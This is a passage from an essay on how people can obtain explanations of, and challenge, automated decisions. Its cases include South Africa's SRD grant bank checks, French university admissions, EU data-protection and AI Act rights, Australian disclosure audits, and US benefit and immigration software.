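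The campaigners also needed evidence from individual cases. Refused applicants described in affidavits how old database entries or other people's money had disqualified them, and the government didn't contradict them. In 2021, before the 2022 rules, a report by a South African research unit and the National Treasury estimated that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, about 35 per cent, were being wrongly rejected, largely because the employment data was one to two years old. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, on appeal, the campaigners cited a database error rate of 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of internal appeals failed. That failure rate doesn't show that the refusals were correct, because an appeal that considers only the original information will usually repeat the original mistake.

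The Treasury argued that no other method gives such reliable evidence of what people live on, and that without the bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone. This is a serious objection, because the High Court's order leaves SASSA with little except the applicant's own declaration and answers to a questionnaire. The campaigners had suggested a milder alternative for the bank checks, in which SASSA would report within six months on how it would correct the faults and ignore the results until the court was satisfied. That would have dealt with the loans and the double counting without ruling out a better check. The Treasury also warned that expanding the grant as the court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*).

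Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Its judges questioned whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online, but reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that when the social development department later briefed Parliament, it was still waiting for the ruling and couldn't finalise its plans for permanent income support until then. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends the original order, so applicants can't yet rely on the High Court's ruling.

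### An error in one case or a fault in the rule

More causal detail would have done little to help the campaigners challenge the bank check. If SASSA had published all its code, they would have learned that the check counts a borrowed R650 as income, which they already knew. They had to compare that rule with the grant's purpose. By contrast, a statement that Houston wanted better teaching would not have helped a teacher who thought SAS had mixed up her class with another.

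Causal detail is most useful to people who want to find an error in their own case, and value-based explanation to people who want to challenge the rule. A claimant whose file contains a stranger's tax record needs to know that the office found £9,000 from a particular employer, so she can reply that she never worked there. She doesn't need the office's cost ratio. A claimant who had to hide her address from a violent husband may agree with every fact in her file, but she needs to know why the office treats an undeclared address as a sign of fraud and whether it has considered people in her position.

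Many challenges need both causal and value-based explanations. The people who lost care in Idaho had to obtain the budget tool's formula and the data behind it before they could show that the tool was unreliable. English students in 2020 knew the government's aim, but most of the protest came once they could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions. A South African whose name appears in an old unemployment record has to learn which database caused the refusal, even if she thinks the databases should play no part in the decision.

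The legal standard also affects how much a value-based explanation helps in court. The Houston teachers challenged both the rule and its application, and lost on the rule because the district needed only a rational aim. Under the South African standard, the district would have had to say what research it had done and why it preferred value-added scores to, for example, more classroom observation. The teachers might still have lost, but they could have disputed the district's research and reasons.

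### Refusals from French universities

Some people who receive a refusal have no legal argument but want to know why they should accept it. Tajouri and colleagues examine French university admissions for signs of what might persuade such people. Their framework draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished several ways an action can be rational, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds when it wins the reasoned agreement of its audience. The researchers describe four models, each of which can be used to explain or justify a decision.

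| Model | As an explanation | As a justification | In French admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the algorithm works | The algorithm meets scientific standards | Staff helped with the platform, but applicants wanted advice on where to apply |
| Norm-oriented | Which norms the designers followed | The system complies with a norm | The ministry cited the law, but applicants cited merit |
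| Expressive | The designers' actual motives and values | Values that the recipient shares | The ministry valued efficient matching, but families found it dehumanising |
| Communicative | A conversation that helps the recipient understand | An exchange of arguments about whether the decision is right | Applicants rarely had the opportunity |

Tajouri and colleagues conclude that existing attempts to justify refusals largely fail, and that dialogue is the most promising alternative. One reason the attempts fail is that universities answered questions applicants had not asked. A student who wants to know why a psychology department rejected her learns nothing useful from hearing that the matching algorithm is stable.

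Universities don't have time for dialogue with applicants. Applicants for first-degree courses file around 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities, and a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 further requests. A professor who spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 requests would need more than six 40-hour weeks. Departments often send standard replies instead, some of them computer-generated.

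There is also little evidence that dialogue would work. The case material, mainly from the book *Contester Parcoursup* (2024) by Annabelle Allouch and Delphine Espagno-Abadie, shows that applicants want to talk to somebody, but it doesn't show that talking changes their minds. Many hope to convince the department that they deserve a place. If places are limited, a department that accepts an applicant because they argued persuasively has to turn away someone else, who may be just as good but less confident in an argument.

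One case in the book suggests that an applicant may find the truth more useful than a persuasive reply. A department rejected a student with a respectable record from its master's course in notarial law, and she felt that it had ignored her internships and her plan to become a notary. According to Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, the regulations forbid universities to select master's students by their grades, but a director of a law programme told them that selection is in practice based on grades. The admissions platform then records that a rejected applicant's level was "satisfactory" while successful applicants were "excellent". If she learned that her grades had decided the matter, she could argue that the refusal was unlawful. A friendly conversation about her career plans might satisfy her more but leave her unaware of her strongest argument.

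Tajouri and colleagues recognise that a justification can be strategic, with the organisation giving reasons it expects people to accept instead of the true ones. They imagine an employer that rejects everyone from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and claims to be supporting the local economy. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision therefore needs to know the organisation's actual grounds for it.

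### What EU law now demands

European data-protection law entitles people to some of this information. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The GDPR gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The agency claimed trade secrecy, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the right includes.

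In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a credit agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's personal data to reach a result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because the person couldn't use either to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

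The word "actually" means that an agency can't comply by composing a plausible argument for a result it reached in another way, so the reasons that Justifiable AI generates would not meet this duty. The judgment also addresses trade secrecy, the problem that ended the Houston scores. If an organisation claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion on such information. A European teacher with a secret score might therefore get an explanation, whereas the Houston teachers got the district to stop using the scores against them.

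Both public bodies and companies have to follow the GDPR, but this right applies only to decisions that software makes without a human. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court interpreted this broadly and held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The benefits office's fraud score might count too, if officials nearly always follow it and the consequence is serious, such as losing a payment. It is less clear whether opening an investigation would be serious enough.

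The explanation CK can demand is mainly causal. She might learn that two recent changes of address lowered her rating, and could then point out that she had moved only once. The right of access wouldn't require the agency to show that it is fair to judge people by how often they move. As Tajouri and colleagues note, the GDPR doesn't explicitly require a decision to be justified.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes a little further. It covers decisions an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if an official makes the final decision. High-risk uses include deciding on public benefits, university admissions and asylum claims. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The "main elements"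 could well include the rule the office applied and the facts it relied on, which would bring the explanation close to case reasons. But the Act doesn't define "explanation", and courts have yet to decide how much "main elements" covers.

The right also has a gap, because the Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. A European version of Robodebt or of the South African bank check would therefore probably fall outside Article 86, although either could do great harm. The GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated decisions about people whatever kind of software makes them.

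Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force a few days earlier postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments don't appear to have changed the date for Article 86, which is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, but they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A public body could argue that no benefits system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. Until a court or the legislature settles this, claimants can't be sure they can use the right.

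The delay causes a practical problem even if the claimant is correct, because it also postpones the duties to design high-risk systems to keep logs and to store those logs for at least six months. Someone might therefore be entitled to an explanation from an office that no longer has the information to provide one.

### Records that outsiders can use

People need records both to find errors and to challenge rules. The tax record in a claimant's file shows whether the office confused her with somebody else. SASSA's reports helped to show that the bank check was unfit for its purpose. But people have to know that software was involved before they can ask for such records.

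In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 national agencies that legislation authorises to use automated decision-making. According to Mondaq's summary of the results, four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they used it, nine (39 per cent) mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten (43 per cent) didn't mention it in the information they must publish about their work. None had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions. More than two years earlier, the royal commission on Robodebt had recommended that departments say on their websites, in plain language, when they automate decisions and how the process works.

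Some of the ten silent agencies may have had nothing to report, since an agency that is allowed to automate decisions doesn't necessarily do so, but the public couldn't tell which. The Commissioner recommended that agencies list the decisions they automate, give examples, and publish their policies. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies whether they use software to make, or strongly influence, decisions with serious effects on people. The requirement covers simple programs as well as AI, and recommendations as well as final decisions, so it would apply to a new scheme like Robodebt. People would learn which kinds of decisions and personal information are involved, but someone who lost a payment would still have to ask for the reasons.

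A record can also meet an agency's own standards but leave out what a court would need. In the United States, officials who make the initial decisions on disability benefits must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It leads them through the five questions required by the regulations: whether the claimant is working, whether the condition is severe, whether it is on an official list of disabling conditions, whether the claimant could do their former job, and whether they could do any other work. eCAT uses the official's answers to produce a standard document that becomes the agency's explanation of the decision. Administrative law judges and federal courts rely on this document when they review a case.

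Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that the design of a program that officials use to decide claims can change how they apply the law. If the law allows two approaches to reasoning about a claim but the program makes one impossible or awkward, officials will tend to use the other. The explanation won't mention the approach they didn't use, and a judge will have no reason to ask about it. The claimant would see reasons for her case that look like the official's own. Because American courts judge an agency by the grounds it relied on, she may find it hard to prove that the program kept the official from considering other grounds.

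Talbert's main evidence is that version 9.0 of eCAT stopped officials from inadvertently using Rule 204.00 to decide a claim. The agency changed the software but not the regulation. This shows that a software update can control how officials use a rule, but not that anybody lost a benefit. If the law never allowed Rule 204.00 to decide those claims, the update merely prevented a mistake. A claimant who disagrees with the result can also get a fresh decision from an administrative law judge, who isn't limited to the options eCAT offered the first official.

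Talbert's example from immigration is stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a program that recommends whether to detain people or release them while their cases continue. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, which cut releases by about half, according to research he cites. Officials could still have given a sensible reason for detaining each person. Someone reading a single file would have seen a recommendation to detain, but not that the program could no longer recommend anything else.

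Talbert wants agencies to disclose which options a mandatory program blocks, in what order it makes officials consider the evidence, and which parts of the official explanation it controls. If a change to the program substantially alters the results or the reasoning available to officials, he thinks the agency should consider whether the law requires it to invite public comment first, as it must for many new rules. He doesn't ask for the source code, which would be of little use here. A dated list of the options the program offered would let a detainee's lawyer see that "release" had disappeared, and ask the agency who removed it and why.
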